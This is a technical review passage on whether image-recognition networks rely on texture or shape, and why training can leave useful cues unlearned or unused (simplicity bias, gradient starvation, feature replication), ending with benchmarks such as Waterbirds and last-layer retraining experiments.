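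The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, but only 28% when the researchers cut each image into 36 pieces and shuffled them. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape. A modern training recipe for the same network more than doubled the accuracy it kept after shuffling, and the CLIP network came close to people on every test. Better training did not help every network, since EfficientNet remained very sensitive to shuffling.

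The conclusion is too strong. The alterations were not equally severe, so the results don't allow a fair ranking of the two cues. Burgert and colleagues measured how much of each cue survived, using image statistics such as fine-scale variation for texture and edge preservation for shape. On average, smoothing left 52% of the texture, while shuffling 36 pieces left 18% of the shape. A network that loses a fifth of its accuracy when about half the texture remains may still depend on texture a good deal.

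These results count against the simplest version of the texture claim. Shuffling left the texture measures unchanged, so a network that used only texture should have coped easily, and the basic ResNet-50 did not. But the shuffled pictures also contain a grid of artificial edges that no network saw during basic training, and Geirhos and colleagues distrusted silhouettes for the same reason. Modern training often blanks out parts of the images, which Burgert and colleagues admit resembles shuffling, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with damaged pictures.

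The dispute is partly about terminology. Each of the 36 pieces is about 37 pixels wide, large enough to hold an eye or part of a wheel. Burgert and colleagues call this local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and accept that a texture may contain small shapes, as the crowd of bottles does. Whichever term is used, ImageNet networks with basic training depend heavily on small pieces of the image, more than people do.

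The cue that matters most also varies with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical and aerial images and repeated the tests. Removing colour did the most damage on most of the medical collections, though not on one of chest X-rays, which are grey. Smoothing away texture hurt much more on aerial images than on the others, which makes sense when the categories are things like fields and residential areas. A network that learned to ignore texture would do worse on aerial images, which is a reason to doubt that relying on texture is a fault in itself.

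### Measuring each cue by itself

Kim and colleagues built a replacement for the cue-conflict test. They chose ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. They collected 300 images per category, 6,000 in all, and processed them to leave only the relevant cue. People agreed much more about these images, with a kappa of 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture.

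The new score for each picture is 1 divided by the position of the correct label in the network's full ranking of categories. The average over all the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. For example, a network that ranks the correct label 1st, 2nd and 100th on three shape pictures has a shape sensitivity of (1 + 1/2 + 1/100) / 3 ≈ 0.50. Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference, which is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two, but they report the sensitivities separately because a network that is good at both can have the same preference as one that is bad at both.

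On this test an ordinary ResNet-50 has no clear preference between shape and texture. Its preference for texture is 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. Kim and colleagues then compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways. On the cue-conflict test, adversarial training greatly increased shape bias, by more than methods designed to teach shape did. On the new test, it caused no significant change in preference and made the networks no more sensitive to either cue. Methods that mix two images or mask part of one increased sensitivity to both cues.

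The new test also resolves a contradiction about ordinary ImageNet accuracy. When cue preference was measured with the cue-conflict pictures, the versions of ResNet-50 that favoured texture were more accurate, but when Kim and colleagues varied the network's design instead of its training, the designs that favoured shape were more accurate. When the new pictures were used and the training varied, accuracy rose with sensitivity to both shape and texture. This modestly supports the idea that using more cues is better, but only for accuracy on familiar kinds of images, not for out-of-distribution or robust accuracy.

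The original experiment was meant to find which cue decides the answer when an ordinary photograph contains both. This test presents each cue in pure form, so it measures only what a network can recognise from one cue alone. Kim and colleagues also argue that their test is correct partly because its results match what they expected each training method to do. That check is reasonable, but a test that reproduced a mistaken expectation would also pass it.

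### Recognising the whole object

A network can be good at recognising local shape but not at recognising how the parts fit together. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* had already suggested this in 2018. The networks it tested classified some silhouettes correctly but failed on outline drawings and on photographs of glass figurines, which have a clear shape but almost none of the usual surface appearance. They seemed to detect fragments of edge without distinguishing an object's outer boundary from other edges.

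Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, tested this with animal silhouettes. They cut each silhouette in half across the middle, flipped the bottom half to face the other way and rejoined the halves. This preserves local parts, such as a bear's legs, but changes their arrangement. The change should make recognition harder for someone who relies on the whole form, but barely affect a network that relies on local pieces. Baker and Elder concluded that the networks lacked people's sensitivity to the arrangement of parts.

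Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that plain black figures can hide subtle differences. They made pairs of pictures from the same 16 square patches, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

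Each pair came from an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a caption. For a wolf and an elephant, the generator computed the change that would make the picture more like a wolf, then rearranged the patches and computed the change that would make the new arrangement more like an elephant. Adding the two changes together at each step gradually produced patches that fit both animals.

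Because the patches are identical, local details alone cannot distinguish the two pictures. A network earns a point only if it recognises both, since otherwise one that always answered "wolf" would get half the credit on this pair. With nine categories, random guessing gets both right 1 time in 81, or 1.2%.

Doshi and colleagues tested how well 86 networks recognise whole shapes, and the best came close to human performance. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.61%, while SigLIP, a vision transformer of the same size trained to match images to text, scored 77.78%. Their ImageNet accuracies were almost the same, at 76.35% and 74.96%, so accuracy on ordinary photographs is a poor guide to whether a network recognises whole shapes.

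Training on stylised images and adversarial training both increased shape bias on the cue-conflict test but barely changed the anagram score. Across all the networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that how well networks recognised the shapes in the original cue-conflict pictures was related to how well they recognised edge drawings, but not silhouettes. A network can therefore have a high shape bias because it uses edges well, without recognising the whole object.

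Doshi and colleagues also looked for the mechanism by restricting attention, the step in which each patch in a vision transformer collects information from other patches. They started with DINOv2, a transformer that learned from unlabelled images and scored 61.11%. When each patch could collect information only from patches within one or two places of it, DINOv2's anagram score collapsed, most of all when the restriction was in the middle layers. When each patch could collect information only from more distant patches, the score hardly changed. The low-scoring transformer was less affected by losing its distant connections. This is better evidence than a comparison of scores, because the researchers changed only the attention within a single network.

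It is still unclear which part of the training produced the better scores, because the high-scoring networks differ from the ImageNet transformer in both how they learned and how many images they saw. DINOv2, for example, trained on 142 million images, about a hundred times as many as ImageNet. The anagrams are also made to look like black paint on a grey background, and a network that has seen more kinds of pictures may handle that style better regardless of how it uses shape.

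A larger study by Kato, He and colleagues (*iScience*, September 2026) is less favourable to the best networks. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they compared people with more than 200 networks on 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some pictures were black silhouettes, some were textures with no outline, and others filled the frame with many small copies of an object, which preserves its details but destroys its overall form. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all these conditions. When only the silhouette identified the object, the networks did worse than people. Networks trained on images with text were closer to people overall, but lost that advantage when the overall form was disrupted or was the only cue.

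A follow-up experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with small crosses. People still named them easily. Most of the networks failed completely, and labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens, chain mail or nematodes. All four are ImageNet categories, and a field of small crosses does look like some of them. As with the stars and moons, nothing in the picture marks the outline as the intended answer. The experiment is good evidence that networks follow the pattern when it competes with the outline, but weaker evidence that they can't detect the outline at all.

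This may also explain why these results look worse than those of Doshi and colleagues, whose pictures contained no competing texture. A network could recognise whole shapes fairly well and still rely on a strong local pattern when one is present.

Another possibility is that networks can't join short pieces of edge into an outline, as people do when they look at a cartoon. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on 50 people and 1,038 networks, using black-and-white pictures of objects such as bananas and shovels broken into fragments. Networks seem capable of this in principle. In experiments described in Kempner Institute's *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step*, even simple networks, with no feedback from later layers to earlier ones, joined such fragments into outlines. But training on labelled photographs may not teach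 networks to do this.

Most of these tests treat shape as an outline. But a person looking at a teapot from above sees little of its usual outline and still recognises it from the shading and the inner edges of the lid and spout. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), by Baker, Cutler and colleagues, uses 120,000 pictures of 3D computer models seen from many angles, with the textures of other objects. It notes that the usual tests leave out shading, shadows and internal contours. A network that does badly on silhouettes might still use these other cues, so silhouettes alone can underestimate how much shape information it encodes.

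### Whether people use every cue

The experiments support premise 2 less than people usually assume. In Burgert and colleagues' study, removing colour or smoothing texture barely affected how well people recognised objects. This shows that people can do without those cues, but not whether they use them when they have them.

In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, the five people shown only textures recognised almost all of them, so people can use texture when it is all they have. When shape and texture disagreed, other participants chose the shape, though this may be partly because the transferred textures were hard to recognise. These results suggest that people know many cues for familiar objects but give them very unequal weight.

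People may not learn cues other than shape when they learn new objects. In experiments by Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, most people sorting artificial figures kept relying on shape and missed a more predictive cue, while the network switched to it.

The human advantage in these tests seems to come more from a strong prior preference for shape than from using many cues. Shape survives most changes of lighting, surface and surroundings. That would support the argument that networks should learn cues that are more stable, but it gives little support to the idea that they should simply learn a greater number of them.

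Laboratory tests may understate the range of cues people use to recognise objects. A participant who sees a picture for a fifth of a second and chooses from 16 answers has no time to inspect a surface or consider whether an object fits its setting. Burgert and colleagues accept that brief exposures and a short list of categories may not reflect how people see in daily life. Someone looking for a friend's grey coat on a crowded rack, for example, uses colour and texture because the coats all have much the same shape.

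Testing children can help show whether adults recognise objects as they do because of decades of visual experience. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023), in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, tested 146 children aged 4 to 15. The children relied mainly on shape, as adults do, and even those aged 4 to 6 recognised distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet. Huber and colleagues also estimated how many images the children had seen in their lives, and concluded that children become this robust with relatively little visual experience compared with networks that match people's robustness. This is evidence against the view that human robustness comes only from seeing enough images. However, the study can't show that relying on shape makes children robust, because they also differ from networks in many other ways, such as seeing moving scenes and handling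 the objects they look at.

### Why a different strategy need not cause the failures

If a network recognises zebras by their stripes and a person recognises them by their shape, the network will call a striped sofa a zebra. It will still be right about nearly every real zebra, in any setting. Its strategy causes errors only on images where stripes and zebras don't appear together. All four networks in the cue-conflict experiment recognised the original photographs about as well as people did, so the difference in strategy did not make them less accurate on those images.

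Geirhos and colleagues suggest that noise, rain and snow corrupt an object's fine surface more than its outline, so a network that relies on the surface should perform worse in those conditions. Something like this may well be true, but the behavioural tests show only that networks and people give different answers to hybrid, shuffled or hollowed-out pictures. The press coverage of the *iScience* study extends the findings to self-driving cars in fog, which the reported experiments did not test.

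Comparing networks with each other is not enough either. Doshi and colleagues found that the networks with high anagram scores also coped better with noise and relied more on the object than on its background. Better use of whole shape could explain both, but so could the larger and more varied image collections that many of these networks trained on, which might have improved shape recognition and resistance to noise separately.

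Stylised training raises a network's shape bias, and Geirhos and colleagues found that it also makes the network more resistant to most kinds of distortion. But the increased use of shape may not be the cause of that resistance. In Doshi and colleagues' tests, the same kind of training did little to improve recognition of whole objects, so better whole-object recognition is probably not what protected the network. The network may have learned to use edges better, or it may have benefited from seeing more kinds of images. Burgert and colleagues cite earlier work in which stylised images improved robustness whether or not they increased shape bias.

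Adversarial training raises a network's shape bias on the cue-conflict test, so making a network robust to deliberate attacks can change its scores. This doesn't show that changing the cues a network uses will make it robust, and none of the tests in this section involves an attacker. Kim and colleagues' results also cast doubt on whether adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to shape, since they found no increase when they measured the cues separately.

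A network's answers to these pictures, like its answers to X-rays with swapped markers, can't show whether its representation lacks the right cue or its last layer doesn't use it. Burgert and colleagues cite studies that found shape information in the later layers of networks that did not consistently use it. Learning a richer representation would add little in those networks.

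## Why training leaves useful features unlearned or unused

Ordinary training can fail to learn a useful cue, or learn it but give it almost no weight, even when the code and labels are correct. In the simplest case, each image is represented by only two numbers.

### A strong cue and a weak one

Suppose a program reduces each photograph to two numbers, one measuring how green the ground is and the other a faint trace of horns. Every cow in the training set has the values 1 and 0.1, and every other animal has −1 and −0.1. Either number alone predicts the label perfectly, but the green cue is ten times as strong.

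A logistic regression is a last layer with nothing before it. Here it has one score, and a positive score means "cow". Gradient descent starts with both weights at zero, and for each cow it changes them by

change in wᵢ = step size × (1 − p) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is the cue's value and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For other animals, both the values and the direction of the push change sign, so the weights move the same way. The factor 1 − p is the same for both weights, so every step moves the green weight ten times as far as the horn weight. The ratio stays at 10:1 however long training lasts.

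A cue's contribution to the score is its weight times its value. Green has 10 times the weight of the horns and a value of 1 to their 0.1, so it contributes 100 times as much. When p reaches 0.99, the score is about 4.6, and the horns contribute less than 0.05 to it.

If we test the model on cows in a desert and other animals on lawns, the green cue changes sign. A cow's score is then about −4.55 + 0.05 = −4.5, which gives "cow" a very low probability. The model misclassifies every test image, although the horns alone are enough to classify them all correctly. New weights would fix this, but learning them requires photographs in which green ground doesn't predict the label.

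A model should not always spread its decision over both cues, because doing so can make it easier to attack. An attacker who can move the two numbers in any direction must move them a distance of about 1.005 to change the trained model's answer, and no other set of weights requires a larger move. A model with weights of 1 and 10, which gives the cues equal influence, does a little better in the desert, where its scores are exactly zero instead of confidently wrong. But a move of about 0.2, a fifth as far, changes its answer, because it relies so much on the faint cue.

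### Simplicity bias

Cues also differ in how complicated a rule the network needs to use them. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures this by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from a cue. A single straight cut on colour separates white swans from most bears, but not from polar bears. Shape would separate them more accurately, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

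Shah and colleagues built artificial data with 50 features per example, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. A single threshold on one feature separated the two classes. On each of the others, the classes alternated in five bands, so separating them took four thresholds. To test which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features changed neither the network's predictions nor the scores behind them. This held even with 249 banded features and one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the bands and made no mistakes, so the failure to use the bands was not due to a lack of capacity or data.

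They found the same thing with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with a zero always above a car and a one always above a truck. Four standard image networks classified these by the digit alone. Shuffling the photographs had no effect, although one of the networks, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks 95.4% of the time when it had only the photographs. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to collages of a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph. Standard networks used the digit and did no better than chance when only one of the other three pictures matched the label.

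For a small case, Shah and colleagues have a proof. Each example has d numbers. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other, so it has three bands. The rest are random noise. After a fixed number of training steps, a network with one hidden layer of k units has, with high probability, weights of roughly these sizes in each unit:

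simple cue: 2/√k

three-band cue: at most of order 1/(√(dk) · log d)

The weight on the simple cue is larger by a factor of about √d, and the weight on the three-band cue barely changes from its random starting value. Giving the simple cue more weight reduces the loss immediately. The three-band cue averages zero in both classes, so giving it more weight doesn't reduce the loss until several units together bend the decision boundary in the right places.

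The proof assumes a single hidden layer, small random starting weights, at least on the order of d² examples, and a loss that drops to zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin. Deep image networks don't meet these conditions, so the evidence for them is experimental. The proof does show that the hidden layer itself fails to learn the cue, which tests of a network's answers can't establish.

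This bias can reduce accuracy even when the test images resemble the training images. In another of the artificial datasets, the simple cue was right for only 95% of examples, while every banded cue was right for all of them. The networks still relied on the simple cue and scored 94% to 95% on new examples, although the bands would have given them 100%. They fitted between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions. The infrared network for prostate tumours did much the same with the tiles that average chemistry got wrong.

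Shah and colleagues also connect the bias to attacks. The change needed to fool a network would grow with √d if the network used all d cues in their data, but it stays the same size for a network that uses one cue, however many others there are. When they computed a single change that fooled a network on most inputs, more than 99% of it fell on the simple cue. In the cow example, by contrast, using the second cue made the model easier to attack. The result differs here because the neglected cues are about as strong as the one in use. Whether using more cues protects a real network therefore depends on how strong the neglected cues in photographs are, which can't be determined from artificial data.

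In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that so much of this work uses pasted digits and added colour because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They provide one and show that networks with a single hidden layer have simplicity bias.

### Gradient starvation

In the cow example, suppose the ground were twice as green, so that the first cue had a strength of 2. The horns' share of the final score would fall from about 1% to about 0.25%, though the horns had not changed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and showed that a cue present in every example slows the learning of a cue present in only some.

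Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general account. They split a network's behaviour on its training set into separate components, each with a strength s. They write z* for the network's response to a component at the end of training. Component 1 starves component 2 if

dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

which means that making component 1 stronger lowers the final response to component 2. They prove that this happens when component 1 is the stronger and the two are slightly coupled, so that the examples that mainly contain one also contain a little of the other. Where the strong component appears, it raises p, so less of the push of 1 − p remains for the weak one.

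The theorem assumes two classes, two components and a network so wide that its weights barely move during training. The width assumption fixes the components from the start, so training only sets how strongly the network responds to each. Pezeshki and colleagues describe starvation as a failure to discover features, but their theorem is about features that go unused.

Their experiments also cover ordinary networks. In one, the network had to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just fit between them, the network stopped learning the curved boundary and instead learned a line very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and the usual regularisers made no difference.

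In another experiment, the task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong on purpose, so shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 90% of one group of training images, 80% of a second group and 10% of the test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% accuracy on the test images, while the same training on grey images gave 73.0%. Adding a penalty on large scores raised accuracy on the coloured test images to 68.4%. Yet on test images with colour and no digit, the penalised network scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary one. It had also learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so shape could outweigh them. This is good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the researchers chose the penalty's settings using accuracy on the test images, which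 they admit isn't possible in general.

Gradient starvation can't explain all of Shah and colleagues' results. When the simple cue is wrong for 5% of examples, those examples keep changing the weights, yet the networks still don't learn the bands. Some cues go unlearned because learning them would barely reduce the loss, and others because memorising examples is easier for gradient descent.

### The same feature many times over

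The last layer may also neglect a cue because the earlier layers have encoded another one many times. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues (2022) trained a small convolutional network to tell handwritten 1s in reds from 5s in greens. The network represented each image as 32 numbers, of which 26 had a correlation above 90% with colour and 4 had a correlation above 90% with shape. Its accuracy was 99.9% on familiar images and 59.1% when the colours were random, where guessing gives 50%.

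Their analysis considers two equally strong cues, one of which appears d times in the representation and the other once. On such data, gradient descent tends towards the last layer whose decision boundary is farthest from the nearest training examples. That layer gives every feature the same weight, 2/(d + 1), so the repeated cue counts d times as much as the other. If the 26 colour features were exact copies of one cue and the 4 shape features exact copies of another, colour would count 6.5 times as much as shape. Repeating a cue d times has the same effect as making it √d times as strong, so a hundred copies of one cue would outweigh a single copy of another by 100 to 1, as the green outweighed the horns in the cow example.

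Addepalli and colleagues propose this to reconcile two sets of findings. Some studies find that networks ignore complicated cues. Others find that retraining only the last layer improves out-of-distribution accuracy, which would be unlikely if the representation lacked those cues. Their direct evidence comes from one small network trained on coloured digits, and their threshold excludes any number that mixes colour with shape. But the mechanism is simple and doesn't require the useful feature to be missing.

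### The useful side of the bias

The preference for simple cues is one of the leading explanations of why networks work on new images at all, so it is not simply a defect to remove. Large networks have enough weights to memorise their training sets, even when the labels are completely random. Many different rules therefore fit any set of training photographs, and some of them would be useless on new ones. Teney and colleagues note that researchers can build such networks by hand. Gradient descent usually avoids them, and a common explanation is that it finds simple rules first and that simple rules tend to work on new images.

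In Shah and colleagues' proof, all but two of the d numbers in each example are noise. Training gives the noise very little weight, so the network makes almost no errors on new examples, but training also leaves the weight on the three-band cue at its starting value. Making the network use everything that fits the training labels would also make it use features that fit them only by coincidence.

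Pezeshki and colleagues accept that gradient starvation can help. If the dominant cue is equally reliable in the test images, neglecting the other cues protects the network from overfitting. The bias does harm when the dominant cue stops being reliable, or when, as in Shah and colleagues' noisy data, it was less reliable than another cue even in training.

### Choosing between cues takes extra information

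Teney and colleagues point out that if every bird in a training set appears against a blue sky, and no other picture contains any sky, nothing in the data favours the bird's shape over the sky. This holds for any training method. If one researcher wants a bird detector and another wants a sky detector, but both use the same photographs, labels and method, they get the same network. Shown a bird on a lawn, the network should answer "yes" for the first researcher and "no" for the second, so it fails one of them.

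More photographs of the same kind don't help, and neither does a larger network. Setting some photographs aside to choose the best of several networks doesn't help either, because a network that detects only sky gets a perfect score on those too. A method can favour shape only if its designer builds that preference in. The people who sorted Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers' artificial figures already had a preference for shape.

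Extra information can distinguish between models that fit the training data equally well. Teney and colleagues list training images from several known sources, pairs of images that differ in one relevant respect, data that change over time, and knowledge of the particular task. A small set of unusual images, or an expert who inspects which features each network uses, can also help to choose between trained networks.

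In the coloured digits, shape matched the label 75% of the time in both groups of training images, while colour matched it 90% of the time in one group and 80% in the other. A method that knows which group each image came from can detect that the colour cue is unstable. When the two groups are mixed together, colour is the better predictor, so training rewards a network for relying on it.

The link between an object and its background is rarely exact, because most image collections contain a few birds on lawns. A network could learn from these exceptions that the background doesn't define the bird, but there may be very few of them. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a standard network to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where only 0.85% of the training images showed blond men. It was right 94.6% of the time overall, but 40.4% of the time for blond men.

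The limit applies to choosing between cues, and a network can still learn both. Pezeshki and colleagues use the example of a chess book that marks the best move in each diagram with a red arrow. A network trained on it will learn to follow arrows, which wouldn't matter much if it also learned chess. If a representation encodes both sky and birds, a modest number of photographs of birds on lawns could be enough to retrain the last layer. If it encodes only sky, the network has to learn about birds from those few photographs. This is probably the best theoretical argument for representations that encode more cues. The network still needs extra information to identify the right cue, but it needs less of it.

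### Features that are present but tangled

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different fault, which is that a network may contain everything it needs to give the right answers but organise it badly.

The evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every position produces the picture. Plotting the output of any unit inside it produces another picture, which shows what that unit contributes. The comparison networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing parents from a set of 15. An evolutionary algorithm altered the networks' weights and gradually added units. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

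Kumar and colleagues rewrote the Picbreeder skull network in ordinary layers, then trained a copy by gradient descent from random weights to draw the same skull. The two pictures look identical, but in the Picbreeder network left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network's units show irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the final output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, whereas changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

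The second kind of organisation is called a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate pieces of the network do what one piece could do, for example when one draws the left side of an image and another draws the right. It is entangled because changing one thing also changes others that should be independent of it. This differs from feature replication, in which many units encode the same feature in the same way.

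Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network would look orderly if its units were combined differently. The disorder remained after a standard recombination of the units and after random changes to all the weights at once. It also remained with the simple units that most networks use.

The experiment gives much weaker support for claims about image recognition. The skull network is trained on every pixel, so there are no new images on which it could fail, and nothing in the experiment shows that a tangled network is less accurate. For large models, Kumar and colleagues argue by analogy. The language model GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese, which they take as a sign that it uses separate machinery for the same arithmetic. GPT-4 got both right, and they say this could mean that the machinery has merged or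 only that training covered more cases. If right answers are compatible with tangling and wrong answers count as evidence for it, the behaviour of large models can't test the hypothesis very well.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the way a network represents a function affects how much it forgets when retrained. In their smallest experiment, networks computed the absolute value of x, whose graph is a V. One network was built by hand to treat both arms of the V as a single rule, and others learned the function by gradient descent. They then retrained each network on the right arm only, changing its slope from 1 to 0.25 and back 20 times, and checked whether it still computed the left arm correctly. The hand-built network forgot much less than the others, but only if the slope changed in small steps. It did worse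 than the others when the new target was a saw-tooth instead of a V.

The Picbreeder networks also forgot less than trained ones when the researchers retrained them on part of a picture, such as the mouth of the skull, but not when the new target was an X painted on one side of the face. Forgetting is a measurable harm of poor organisation, though it isn't the same as failing under distribution shift. Good organisation also doesn't guarantee that a network will choose the right cue. Between −1 and 1, the V is identical to one section of a repeating zigzag, so even a well-organised network could have learned the wrong rule.

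### What networks learn first

Kumar and colleagues attribute the tangling partly to the order of learning. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared before anything like a face, and later pictures inherited it. Gradient descent trained a network directly on the finished skull, so there was no stage at which symmetry alone was useful. They suspect that large models have a similar problem when they are trained on calculus and arithmetic at the same time, though they haven't tested this.

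*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows that gradient descent doesn't always start with what a person would call simple. The researchers trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The network fitted its training examples in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it got almost all new ones wrong for tens of thousands of steps and learned the general rule only after about 79,000. Regular patterns had been forming faintly inside it well before then. When the researchers added a second network that rewarded regular, compressible representations, the typical run needed about a twelfth as many steps. Tangled representations may therefore come from the usual training objective, not from gradient descent itself.

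There is also evidence that some networks separate independent factors without help. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) trained transformers on sequences generated by five independent processes. The transformers learned to encode each process separately, which takes 10 dimensions, rather than encode every combination of the five, which would take 242. But the cues in a photograph are seldom independent. For example, a cow's horns and outline usually appear together with grass.

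## Experiments that make networks learn or use more of the available cues

Researchers test whether a network never learned a useful cue or learned it and ignored it. They build image datasets in which they know both the useful cue and the spurious one, then check which of the two they can recover from the trained network.

### Benchmarks with a known spurious cue

The most widely used dataset is Waterbirds, which combines photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Of the 4,795 training images, 4,555 show the bird in its usual surroundings, and 240 show a waterbird on land or a landbird over water.

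A program that used only the background would be right on 95% of images like these and wrong on every mismatched one. Average accuracy doesn't show this failure, so researchers sort the test images into four groups, one for each pairing of bird type and background, and report the accuracy of the group with the lowest score, called worst-group accuracy. They use the same measure for CelebA, the celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare, with groups defined by hair colour and sex.

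Camelyon17 is a harder and more realistic case. It contains microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to predict whether the centre of each image contains a tumour. Researchers train the network on images from three hospitals and test it on images from another. Nobody has a list of the cues that differ between hospitals, so researchers can't group the images by spurious cue.

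### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the original test images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A second network, trained without any mismatched images (waterbirds on land or landbirds on water), scored only 38.4% on the original images but 94% on the grey ones, about the same as a network trained with balanced backgrounds (94.7%). It had learned to recognise the birds well, but its predictions often followed the background when the two conflicted.

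This happens because the network's score for a whole picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Suppose that in a picture of a duck in a forest, the duck contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and the trees contribute −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". Giving the trees less weight would correct the answer without changing how the network detects ducks.

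The remedy follows directly:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on all the training images.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze everything before it.
3. Take labelled images that were not used in training, and keep equal numbers from each group. This means all the images in the smallest group and a random sample from each of the others.
4. Feed these images through the frozen network, and fit a new last layer to the representations, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
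5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random samples, and average the ten sets of weights.

Reusing the training images in step 3 works noticeably worse. The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly with this method, ordinary training and group DRO. Group DRO, the strongest competing method at the time, trains the whole network and concentrates on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

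| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 98.1 | 46.9 | 95.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 93.5 | 88.9 | 92.9 |
| Last layer retrained | 92.9 | 94.2 | 88.3 | 91.3 |

Average accuracy fell because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and the background indicates the correct label in 95% of training images.

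Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the images that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, in which a handwritten digit is pasted above a second picture. This time the network had no earlier training on other photographs. When the digit always matched the label, the network relied on the digit and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the second picture's category with high accuracy when that picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a small photograph of a car or a truck. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images, however, a new last layer on the frozen representation could classify these photographs nearly as accurately as a network trained on photographs alone.

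Shah and colleagues' networks may therefore have encoded more than could be seen from their outputs. The claim that networks neglect complicated cues still holds for their decisions, but for their representations it seems to hold mainly when the spurious cue is perfectly predictive and far simpler than the useful one.

### What the earlier remedies had changed

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) found that group DRO mostly learned a better last layer, although many researchers had assumed that such methods work by giving the network better features. The paper retrained the last layer of networks trained in different ways, using the same balanced data each time. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO before this step, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across all the image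 and text benchmarks, no special training method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points after last-layer retraining.

This is good evidence against the idea that networks fail on these benchmarks because their representations are incomplete. But such evidence is easy to find on Waterbirds, because nearly everyone who uses it starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. When Izmailov and colleagues took such a ResNet-50 and fitted only a last layer, without training the network itself on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. A larger network pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger version of ImageNet that includes many of the same bird species, reached 94% without such training and 94.3% with it. A ResNet-50 that started from random weights did poorly. So the features for recognising birds came largely from the earlier training, and Izmailov and colleagues advise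 against using Waterbirds as the main test of how well a method learns features.

CelebA is a slightly better test, though pretrained features do well on it too. The highest worst-group accuracy was 88.3% for a network that had never trained on the celebrity photographs and 92.2% for one that had.

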